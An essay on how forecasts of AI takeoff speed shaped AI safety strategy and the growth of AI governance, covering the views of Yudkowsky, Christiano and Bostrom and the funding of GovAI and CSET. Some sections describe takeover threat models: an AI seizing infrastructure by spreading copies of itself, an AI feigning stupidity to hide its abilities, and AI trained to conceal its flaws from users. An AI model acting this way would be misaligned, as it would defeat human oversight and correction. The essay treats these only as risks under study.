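# Gradual AI takeoff and the turn of AI safety toward governments and the public

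## Why early AI safety strategy left governments and the public aside

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. It began around 2000 with a handful of people, most of them outside universities. For about the first fifteen years, they treated the problem mainly as one of mathematics and engineering, and gave legislatures and voters little role in their plans. By the mid-2020s, many people in the field were drafting bills, briefing ministers and writing for the general public.

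One explanation for AI safety's turn toward governments and the public is that forecasts changed. Early researchers mostly expected a single project to go from roughly human-level AI to something vastly superhuman within days or months, which would leave parliaments little time to act. Many of them later came to expect a transition lasting years and spread over many companies, which would give governments time to pass laws. This reasoning could be sound without having influenced anyone, and its influence is hard to judge because several other things changed in the same period.

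### Takeoff and timelines

*Takeoff* is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and usually happens inside one project. A gradual takeoff, which many authors call "slow", lasts years or longer and involves many developers. *Timelines*, by contrast, are estimates of how long it will be until human-level AI arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, also distinguishes when advanced AI arrives from how quickly things change afterwards.

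AI could arrive late and take off quickly, or arrive early and take off gradually. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a 2013 meeting, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines an AI project "30 years from now" that is about to destroy the world. In this scenario, little happens until about 2043, and then AI takes off within days or weeks. A legislature would see few signs of danger for thirty years and then have no time to respond. Suppose instead that AI matches people in 2028 but doesn't leave them far behind until 2040. The legislature would have very little warning before 2028, but would then have twelve years of mounting evidence to act on.

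Yudkowsky's remark was offhand, but long timelines were normal at MIRI. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI part II* quotes Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, as saying that he did not think human-level AI was likely within a decade or two. He wanted work to start anyway because he thought making such AI safe would take several decades of preparation. So the early neglect of government did not come from a belief that human-level AI was close.

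Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known attempt to quantify takeoff speed. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow by an average of about 19 per cent a year for four years, faster than it ever has, before it grew by 100 per cent in a single year.

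Nothing like either has happened, so takeoff, measured by growth in world output, has not begun. Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists past doublings of output, starting with one that took a thousand years and ended around the year 1000. Later doublings took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, a growth rate of just under 5 per cent a year. Growth has since slowed to roughly 3 per cent.

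Every hearing, summit and statute on AI so far came before takeoff. If those years were useful, it was because human-level AI had not yet arrived and transformed the economy. That is a fact about timelines, so it cannot count as evidence that a gradual takeoff gives governments room to act.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that this measure can miss years of smooth AI progress while AI is still too small a part of the economy to show up in the total. For example, if AI made up one part in 20,000 of world output and grew tenfold every year while everything else grew at 3 per cent, total output would be up by a little over 60 per cent after four years, so there would have been no four-year doubling. In the fifth year it would nearly quadruple. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, although the AI sector had grown at the same rate throughout and anyone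 watching that sector would have had years of warning.

### The 2008 classification of strategies

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter for an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, gives the fullest early explanation of why politics looked like the wrong tool. In the draft (Yudkowsky, 2006), Yudkowsky wrote that as of January 2006 he knew of no major works on the subject to cite, which helps explain why one chapter could be so influential.

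The tenth section of Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A *local* strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money to finish a particular task. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone to cooperate. Yudkowsky regarded such plans as hopeless because a single defector can wreck them.

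He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work, given decades. Somebody has to start a movement, build it over years into a force in public policy, and then beat the factions that oppose it. Success also depends on luck and on the public's prior willingness to listen. History books are misleading because they dwell on the movements that won. He wrote that anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to the effort should not bother, and that one life would not be enough. He added that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

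If that were all, the choice would be a matter of patience and temperament. His next step is the important one. The nature of AI, he argued, settles which kind of strategy can succeed, and people have no more say in it than they have in the speed of light. It depends on how much damage one hostile AI can do and how much protection a friendly one can give. ("Friendly AI" was his term for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest.)

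| What a hostile AI can do | What friendly AI can do | Strategy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, but not global catastrophe | A friendly majority can hold off a hostile minority | Majoritarian: most developers must behave well |
| Harm, but not global catastrophe | Even one friendly AI, with human institutions behind it, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can end humanity | The first AI past that threshold can stop all later rivals | Local and very hard: one team must succeed at the first attempt |
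| Any single AI can end humanity | No AI can stop people from building the next one | Unanimous, and so impossible |

Law has an obvious use in the majoritarian case. Yudkowsky compared that situation to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who did not could do only limited damage. Legislators could require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose AIs caused harm. Some mistakes would still occur, but they might not matter as long as most AIs were friendly.

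He did not think that row described our world. He expected a *first-mover effect*, in which everything depends on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses a key threshold of intelligence. His precedent was humans, who crossed a few thresholds slightly earlier than their close cousins, the chimpanzees, and ended up with all the technology.

Yudkowsky borrowed the mechanism from nuclear physics. Each fission in a pile of uranium sets off further fissions. If it sets off 0.9 on average, one fission leads to ten in total and the reaction dies away, but if the average is 1.1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky thought an AI that can improve its own design might cross a similar threshold, where a small difference in ability determines whether it improves a little and stalls or keeps improving rapidly. Outside observers might notice little as it approached that threshold.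 He recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

He acknowledged that he could only imagine what would happen after the line. In his scenario, a fast-thinking AI works out how proteins fold, has laboratories make some to order, and within about a week controls molecular machinery that lets it act on the physical world at its own speed. He estimated that an AI thinking a million times faster than humans would do about 19,500 years of thinking in that week. (Narrow AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures without anything similar happening, but he had a general intelligence in mind.) In his scenario, a government that first noticed the problem during that week could do nothing about it.

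He had no precise calculation and declined to give narrow confidence intervals, but his opinion was that sharp jumps were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He also argued that, under uncertainty, it made sense to prepare for a jump even if one was not likely, because plans for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared, while technical work aimed at a first mover would still be useful if none did. In that case, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly.

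The asymmetry holds for technical work, since a method for building a safe AI still works if progress turns out to be slow, but it does not hold for politics. By Yudkowsky's own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades of movement-building, so a field that waits to see whether a jump comes before recruiting allies will start that work late. His fallback assumed that the political option would still be available later.

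Yudkowsky's argument also depended less on time than later summaries suggest. On the timelines common at MIRI, campaigners did have decades. He expected politics to fail mainly because one careless team anywhere could end the world, so a law that most teams obeyed would not help. Elsewhere in the chapter he drew a general conclusion about technology policy: a small group can speed up a good technology, but slowing a dangerous one requires majority support, which is difficult to win, and halting it altogether tends to require unanimity, which nobody ever gets.

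Together, these ideas suggested that a small team with the decisive insight would be racing other small teams that lacked it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later wrote that in this scenario a reasonably smart winning team could do everything right without lobbying or otherwise involving a government, in a passage reproduced on the index page *Industrial Revolution*. Similarly, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of proposed solutions, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, found that most explained how to align or confine one particular AI, and far fewer explained how to prevent somebody else from creating a dangerous one.

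Not everyone accepted this picture at the time. From June to December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against it on the blog he shared with Yudkowsky, and their exchanges fill most of a thick book by the two men. In 2011 they met again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI does the research that improves AI) would quickly control far more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson made little of the shift because he thought contrarians usually gain in such debates. In 2014 Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project to build general AI, proposed a middle course. The site Reducing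 Suffering quotes him predicting a "semi-hard takeoff" that would last a few years and involve various people and institutions along the way.

### What MIRI planned in 2013

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the 2013 meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI had a bad strategy, and he realised he did not really know what it was. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky spoke for MIRI.

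Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not handling the problem of AI safety and did not expect that to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would find people who could map the theoretical problems to be solved before a safe AI could be built, raise the money to pay them, and run research workshops. He wanted a community of people who would do research rather than try to influence someone else. He also did not hope to hand safety results to whichever project was about to succeed, because the successful project would have to care about safety from the ground up, far more than any AI project then did.

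Two of his remarks tie this plan to the expectation of a sudden jump. He said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation coping if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. He also said that if he saw a gradual commercial route to machines that grasp what people value, he would put his own work on that problem aside and leave it to industry. He expected neither. A gradual takeoff mattered to him more for the visible warnings it would bring than for the extra months. That claim is more specific than "governments would have time" and easier to check.

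Muehlhauser also gave reasons other than takeoff speed for moving MIRI from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013. He said that nobody else was doing the technical work, and that it attracted stronger thinkers and got more traction with academics. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from attempts at the technical problems, and other organisations had taken over much of the strategy and community-building. A small institute could have reached the same plan for these reasons without any view about takeoff.

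The visitors disagreed with much of this. Steinhardt suggested a sliding scale, in which persuading developers earlier to build safety in would reduce the technical work needed but require much more outreach. He also expected ordinary commercial incentives to make people work on giving machines goals that are too complicated to write down by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years. Steinhardt's prediction proved more accurate. Within ten years AI companies were routinely training their products on human feedback, though it is unclear whether that solves the problem Yudkowsky had in mind. MIRI itself turned to policy and public communication a decade after the meeting.

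The expectation of a sudden jump lost ground after 2018, and Christiano's essay was a major reason. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of superhuman AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that evolution did not select them for being good at science, whereas developers will try hard to make every intermediate AI useful. Some readers reported that the essay changed their minds, and at least one moved the other way because he had expected a stronger argument. Open Philanthropy later published a framework for estimating takeoff speed from the computing power used to train AI, which brought a debate based on intuitions closer to forecasting. Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing over the essay line by line in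 September 2021, but strategy no longer started from the assumption of fast takeoff. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already sketched what politics might look like at each speed. Christiano himself expected the step from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI to take years, and he thought this would give policy-makers time to understand what was happening and respond.

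## The case that a takeoff lasting years gives governments time to act

Christiano's hope that policy-makers would have time to respond rests on several claims, which came from different people and can fail separately. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Takeoff lasts years.
2. Weaker AI systems visibly change the world before the most dangerous ones exist.
3. Many developers have AI of similar strength, so safety depends on rules that bind most of them and not on the care of one team.
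4. Governments can get useful rules into force before takeoff ends.
5. Preparation now makes those rules better, or gets them into force sooner.

Someone who accepts all five claims should put more effort into policy and public communication than someone who expects a fast takeoff, but it doesn't follow that policy should get most of the effort. Scott Alexander made the same comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He wrote that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on "building the capacity to steer government and corporate policy".

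### Bostrom's three speeds

The political part of the argument is older than Christiano's essay. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length and described the politics of each. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, thinks his cut-offs roughly match common usage.

| Bostrom's term | Length | What governments and the public can do |
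|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, run grassroots campaigns, negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply the institutions they already have, with too little time to build new ones or solve complicated coordination problems |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Almost nothing, beyond carrying out plans made earlier |

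Most later authors use "slow" differently from Bostrom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that Bostrom measured the clock time between two levels of ability, while Christiano measured growth in world output. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes one such forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years. Combining Christiano's length of takeoff with the hopeful politics of Bostrom's slow case therefore mixes two different scenarios.

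Governments could still act in Bostrom's moderate case. A state whose intelligence agencies were watching for an intelligence explosion could nationalise or shut down a project that seemed to be taking off. He also imagined digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, and laid-off workers protesting until governments raised benefits or guaranteed everyone an income. Such turmoil might wreck a careful response, or it might allow more radical measures than a calm period would. Governments would have to work mostly with the laws and agencies they had at the start. The case for early policy work is therefore stronger if takeoff lasts a few years than if it lasts several decades, which would give people time to build what they needed along the way.

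Bostrom did not develop the argument much further. He thought a slow takeoff improbable, and his book had few practical proposals for governments. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an otherwise admiring review, Brundage (2015) called the book's discussion of society lucid but fairly abstract. For example, Bostrom stressed the importance of collaboration between AI projects but did not suggest how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

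### Whether takeoff lasts years

Bostrom expected a quick takeoff because of a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom defined *optimization power* as the design effort that goes into improving an AI, weighted by quality, and *recalcitrance* as how hard the AI is to improve. He expected optimization power to jump once AI reached human level, first because investors would put in more money and then because the AI would start improving itself. He thought recalcitrance might well fall at about the same time.

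Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, found this unconvincing. Her notes, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), use Google to show how much of its own work a project must do before the feedback matters. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Grace allowed that if a tool helped with nearly everything employees do, they would gain nearly the whole 10 per cent. AI that does AI research would be much closer to that case than a search engine is, so her example does not settle the disagreement, which depends on how much of a project's work its own AI can do.

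*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) objects to fast takeoff on physical grounds. If an AI needs new physical technology to become dominant, it must find out which of many hypotheses about the world are true. Passive observation cannot rule out enough of them, so the AI has to run experiments, which take time however intelligent it is. If it already knew enough to skip them, it would hardly need extraordinary intelligence. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that masters molecular machinery in a week, because somebody would have to carry out the laboratory steps, and almost all of them would have to work the first time.

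The argument that a gradual takeoff gives governments time to act is weaker if an AI could take over using existing technology. Brian Tomasik generally expected a gradual takeoff, but in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) he suggested that an AI with only human-level intelligence might spread copies of itself over the internet and seize control of infrastructure. The takeover could then come at the start of a long takeoff, and the remaining years would be too late for legislation to prevent it.

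### Whether anyone would notice

A long takeoff helps governments only if they can see it happening. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano thought the dispute was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. In Alexander's summary, if weaker systems transform the world first, people could test AIs slightly below human level, see how they behave, and win government support before the situation became desperate.

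In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, argued that the speed of takeoff affects which research safety researchers should choose. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the risk of AI seizing control would never become much more obvious than it was in 2022, so the people already worried about extinction would do most of the research on preventing it. In a gradual takeoff, many of the same problems would appear earlier in ordinary products, and companies would work on them for commercial reasons. The people worried about extinction would then have to guess which problems industry will neglect. That is partly a question of sociology, because it depends on what will be obvious to whom, and when.

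Shlegeris was writing about technical research, but his argument also applies to policy. If a faulty product will alarm regulators anyway, an advocate adds most by working on dangers that no product has revealed. Shlegeris also admitted that he kept assuming a fast takeoff in his own thinking after he had mostly stopped believing in one. People can evidently take a while to change their plans after their forecasts change, which makes it harder to tell from dates alone whether forecasts caused the governance turn.

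One reader of his post replied that companies will train AI systems to conceal their problems, because customers don't complain about problems they can't see. If people reward an AI for answers they like, they also reward bad answers that they mistake for good ones. The risk might then be no more obvious at the end of a long takeoff than at the beginning. The reply was that people do notice when a product they use daily works slightly against them, as many did with Facebook's news feed, and that small AI disasters would also get their attention. The reader thought the Facebook example supported his view, because the company had fixed what users complained about and any subtler harm would have remained.

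Alexander reports two further reasons Yudkowsky doubted that the warnings would appear. First, Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because selling the car requires government approval. If he is right, slow regulators would hold back the useful products that were supposed to serve as warnings. Second, an AI might hide its abilities. If an AI's IQ started at 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could wipe out humanity, its best plan would be to act stupid for a year.

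AI companies could also leave the public uninformed even if the AI deceives no one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a case in which progress is fast inside laboratories but new systems reach the rest of the economy slowly. Outsiders would then know little about what the AI could do until a company decided to release it.

Officials who see that AI is powerful may not conclude that it is dangerous. Each year that AI improves and nothing terrible happens is some evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, and people who depend on AI at work will be reluctant to give it up. So governments will very likely pay attention to AI during a visible takeoff, but it is much less certain that they will pay attention to the risk of losing control of it.

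### Whether rules for many developers are the answer

The claim that many developers will have comparable AI goes back to Hanson. In a reply to Bostrom that Brundage quotes, Hanson said intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate skills. He argued that there is "no one place to improve it", so he could not see how one project would get far ahead of everyone else.

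Tomasik thought it might be more useful to ask whether a few developers or society as a whole would shape the outcome than to ask how long takeoff would last. If a few developers control it, people who want to help should try to influence AI experts or their corporate and military bosses. If society shapes it, institutions and non-technical thinkers matter much more. These debates usually associate a longer takeoff with more developers, but a long takeoff could also involve only a few. Tomasik mentioned that a government might take over AI research and keep its advances secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Such a takeoff could last ten years, and general rules for AI companies would be largely irrelevant to it.

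Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing in 2014 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave two commercial reasons to expect many developers in a slow takeoff. Whoever builds the first general AI will probably license copies to others, and competitors will have time to catch up. They thought this would roughly preserve the current balance of power in the short term and prevent any single failure from being decisive, but they did not think it was clearly good overall.

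Having many developers creates a need for law but also makes it harder to apply. Alexander expected a gradual takeoff to offer many opportunities for influence but no central point of control. In Yudkowsky's 2008 classification, a law that most developers obey is enough only if well-behaved AIs can hold off badly behaved ones, which a takeoff lasting several years does not guarantee. If one careless developer could still cause a catastrophe at the end of the takeoff, governments would need to get nearly every developer to comply within those few years.

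### Why time during takeoff might be worth more

Some people have argued that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought that if AI came soon, coordination would be easier and progress would be less likely to jump, because less spare computing power would have built up.

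Legislators usually regulate in response to something that has already happened, and then need time to draft, pass and implement a rule. They will probably write better rules when very capable AI is in use but the most dangerous kind does not yet exist. A year of work in that period could accomplish as much as several years of earlier hearings about hypothetical systems. It might therefore make sense to reach capable AI sooner if the last stage then goes more slowly.

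Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes away later for each month it adds now. Suppose better chips and better algorithms each account for half of AI progress. If developers stop research for six months while chipmakers carry on, they can quickly make up about three months of lost progress when they resume. The halt adds six months now and takes away three later, so it is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month today. These proportions are only illustrative, but anyone arguing for moving quickly needs an estimate of this kind.

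Bostrom has since moved in a similar direction. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports on a working paper in which he argues mathematically for cautious acceleration, and summarizes his advice in its headline as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth".

There are good reasons to doubt that speeding up AI research now is a good trade for a slower takeoff later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that extra time before an intelligence explosion is useful too, because AI tools could spread through the economy and help governments make better decisions. A company that speeds up its own research today also can't guarantee a slow takeoff, which depends on its rivals and on the technology. Hurrying also uses up time that governments may need now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that managing catastrophic risk depends partly on social processes that nobody can speed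 up at will, such as debating new laws and adapting cultural habits to new technology.

The value of time during takeoff also depends on whether the AI needs fixing. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) observes that a gradual takeoff lets people intervene if the first systems have design flaws. If those systems had the right goals from the start, a fast takeoff would be less disruptive. Few people in AI safety would count on getting the goals right the first time, so most would value the extra years.

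### An illustrative calculation

The chance that policy work succeeds is roughly the product of three probabilities: that takeoff outlasts a government's *response time* (the time from noticing a problem to having a rule in force), that the government notices the danger early enough, and that it then does something useful. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Increase |
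|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff outlasts response time | 0.05 | 0.7 | 14-fold |
| Government notices the danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2-fold |
| Government acts usefully | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| All three | 0.0045 | 0.126 | 28-fold |

Policy work is 28 times as likely to succeed in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one, and most of the gain comes from the top row. That row compares how long the takeoff lasts with how long governments need to act, so it depends on the speed of governments as well as the speed of AI. If legislatures are so slow that even a gradual takeoff gives them enough time only one time in ten, the chance of success falls from 0.126 to 0.018 and the advantage shrinks from 28-fold to fourfold.

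The chance of useful action is the same in both columns because nothing in the argument implies that it should differ. Governments might use the extra time to write better laws, or opponents might use it to weaken them. Even with these fairly generous numbers, policy work fails about seven times in eight.

Hardly anyone is certain about takeoff speed, so the effect on a real person's plans would be smaller than a factor of 28. Alexander reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. With the numbers in the table, policy work would have about an 8.6 per cent chance of succeeding for someone with his view, against 1.7 per cent for someone who gave gradual takeoff only one chance in ten. Moving from the second view to the first makes policy work about five times as attractive, which is enough to change a career.

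The calculation also leaves out how many others will work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that in a slow takeoff, public concern about AI could come to match or exceed support for work on climate change, and total safety work might grow to hundreds of times its earlier amount. This growth would make a good outcome more likely but each early contribution less important. One extra researcher adds 1 per cent to a field of a hundred people but only 0.01 per cent to a field of ten thousand. They therefore advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff, in which little other help would arrive in time, although they considered slow takeoff much more desirable.

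The same reasoning could apply to policy work. If a gradual takeoff will frighten governments into acting anyway, today's advocates may contribute little. Policy work is valuable only when it changes what a government does, so the last row of the table probably makes it look more valuable than it is.

On broader strategy, however, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people should push towards a slow takeoff whenever they had the chance, because it would be so much safer, and that it was a mistake to plan as though a fast one were certain. They gave the example of AI modelled on the brain, which safety researchers had opposed because it would be hard to understand and control. A system that is hard to understand might also be bad at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Yudkowsky had treated the nature of AI as a fact that strategy must adapt to, but Cotton-Barratt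 and Ord thought strategy could influence the speed of takeoff. If they were right, governments could be useful even to someone who expected a fast takeoff, because they might help prevent it.

Tomasik doubted that fast takeoff deserved so much of the field's attention. He argued that if it is improbable enough, the low odds outweigh the greater effect each researcher could have in that scenario. He also thought that studying the most likely future teaches people things they can use elsewhere, such as about international relations, while studying an unlikely one mostly does not.

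### Whether today's policy work will be obsolete

If a gradual takeoff transforms the world, laws written now may no longer fit it. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Bostrom raised a version of this objection, arguing that better solutions would gradually appear during a slow takeoff and make most earlier preparations obsolete. Political preparations seem especially vulnerable. AI could put many people out of work well before it became superhuman, and mass unemployment has often led to unrest. A regulator that had spent years building expertise and good relations with ministers might not survive a change of regime.

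Tomasik replied that early ideas can last a long time. Images from the *Terminator* films still shaped press coverage of AI decades later, so the first frameworks that officials learn may also persist. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that some opportunities close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. Countries will therefore have settled some rules before takeoff shows which ones are needed.

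The objection is strongest against detailed technical rules, which can go out of date within a few years even without a takeoff. It is weaker against giving a regulator general legal power to demand information, or against training officials to understand AI. Also, Bostrom's remark was about a takeoff lasting decades. In one lasting a few years, by his own account, governments would have to rely on the institutions they already had, and an imperfect regulator would be better than none.

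### Why not wait

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments about AI risk, lists the claim that society will have "time to observe, debate, and respond" among the reasons for optimism. The people who moved into policy work accepted this claim but, unlike the optimists, doubted that the response would be quick and competent if nobody had prepared it. They therefore concluded that work should begin now, even if governments will know more later.

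Suppose takeoff lasts four years and officials recognise the danger after one. If they start from nothing and need four years to get a rule into force, they will finish a year too late, but if earlier work has cut that to two years, they will finish with a year to spare. The earlier work would not change the outcome if takeoff lasted six months, which is too short either way, or twenty years, which is long enough either way. It matters most when takeoff and response time are about the same length, which is roughly what someone who expects a takeoff of a few years should assume.

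AI might speed up some of the work, since it could draft a bill in minutes. But the slow parts of politics mostly involve people reaching agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would dramatically speed up the negotiation of treaties and new institutions. They recommend raising awareness now, so that decision-makers need less time to get up to speed at the crucial moments. They also point out that political terms normally last for years. Many of the legislators who face a three-year takeoff will therefore have been elected before it began.

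## The case that AI governance research grew on its own grounds before ChatGPT

A few researchers began preparing governments for advanced AI years before most of the field came to expect a gradual takeoff. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) dates Nick Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center to 2015, three years before Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bostrom evidently thought policy deserved study even though he considered a slow takeoff improbable.

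Researchers in the new field called it AI governance. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, Allan Dafoe (2018) distinguished it from AI safety by what each field studies. Safety researchers study how to build AI systems, while governance researchers study the institutions in which people build and use them.

### Who started it and who paid

Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. GovAI traces its origins to a Yale research group that began in 2016 and an Oxford programme that began in 2017. According to GovAI, its staff had spoken by early 2019 at events involving the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the US Congress. GovAI was still small in 2020, with nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, who published 15 academic papers that year. It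 left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and, according to GovAI, the university would not let him hold both posts.

Much more money went to Washington. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) records another $38.9 million that August, which brought the total to almost $102 million. By about then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy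 by July 2022, along with about $770,000 from two smaller funders. The GovAI figure may leave out money that came through its parent institute, but the gap is still very large.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), and takeoff speed is not among them. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving quickly, and thought officials would then need good advice. It also thought US security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Matheny was a large part of the case, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. The omission of takeoff speed is only weak evidence about what Open Philanthropy believed, because CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication and a funder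 launching a mainstream think tank had little reason to discuss superhuman AI there.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research in 2013, investigated the grant. He had left strategy work partly to other organisations, and by 2019 he could fund one, so his role in the grant doesn't imply that his forecasts had changed.

The same grant page lists a worry that CSET could draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. AI governance in these years therefore grew mostly in research, advice and training, and some of its funders did not yet want new laws.

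People working on AI governance wanted more people to join them. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on using their careers to do good, used its podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* to direct listeners to an essay on AI policy careers by Carrick Flynn, one of Dafoe's colleagues. Open Philanthropy paid for people to study for such careers, according to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*. One of its grants to GovAI, for $2.5 million over two years, was partly meant to develop new researchers. The field was small enough that people could move between its organizations. Helen Toner advised grant-makers at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and then became CSET's director of strategy.

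Some of the growth had nothing to do with superhuman AI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, relatively few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI that could transform the world.

### Policy for an intelligence explosion

The oldest of the field's founding texts comes close to assuming a fast takeoff. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suppose that superintelligence arrives this century, that early versions may quickly build better ones, and that economic growth becomes much faster, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They ask what people should want from governments if all this is true, without trying to prove it.

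People already disagree about what governments should do, so in the chapter Bostrom and his co-authors look for changes of emphasis that would make sense across many political views. Suppose someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today. The circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence should change that weight to *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*, so egalitarians and libertarians still disagree but move in the same direction. The chapter calls this a vector field, after the diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows a direction.

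One of their examples is a guaranteed income. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. If the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, the same payment would take 5 per cent of output, and people who now care little about redistribution might accept it. Growth on that scale takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that rate it would take about two centuries. If output doubled every year or every month, as Robin Hanson thinks it could after human-level AI, it would take six years or six months.

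Nobody knows which company or country will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a small chance of owning everything, so it should be easier to agree on sharing them now than after one side has won. GovAI published a proposal along these lines in 2020, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if those profits ever became an extremely large share of the world economy. A fast takeoff makes such a promise more useful, because there would be no time to negotiate one later, but also harder to enforce, because the winner might be too powerful for any court to control.

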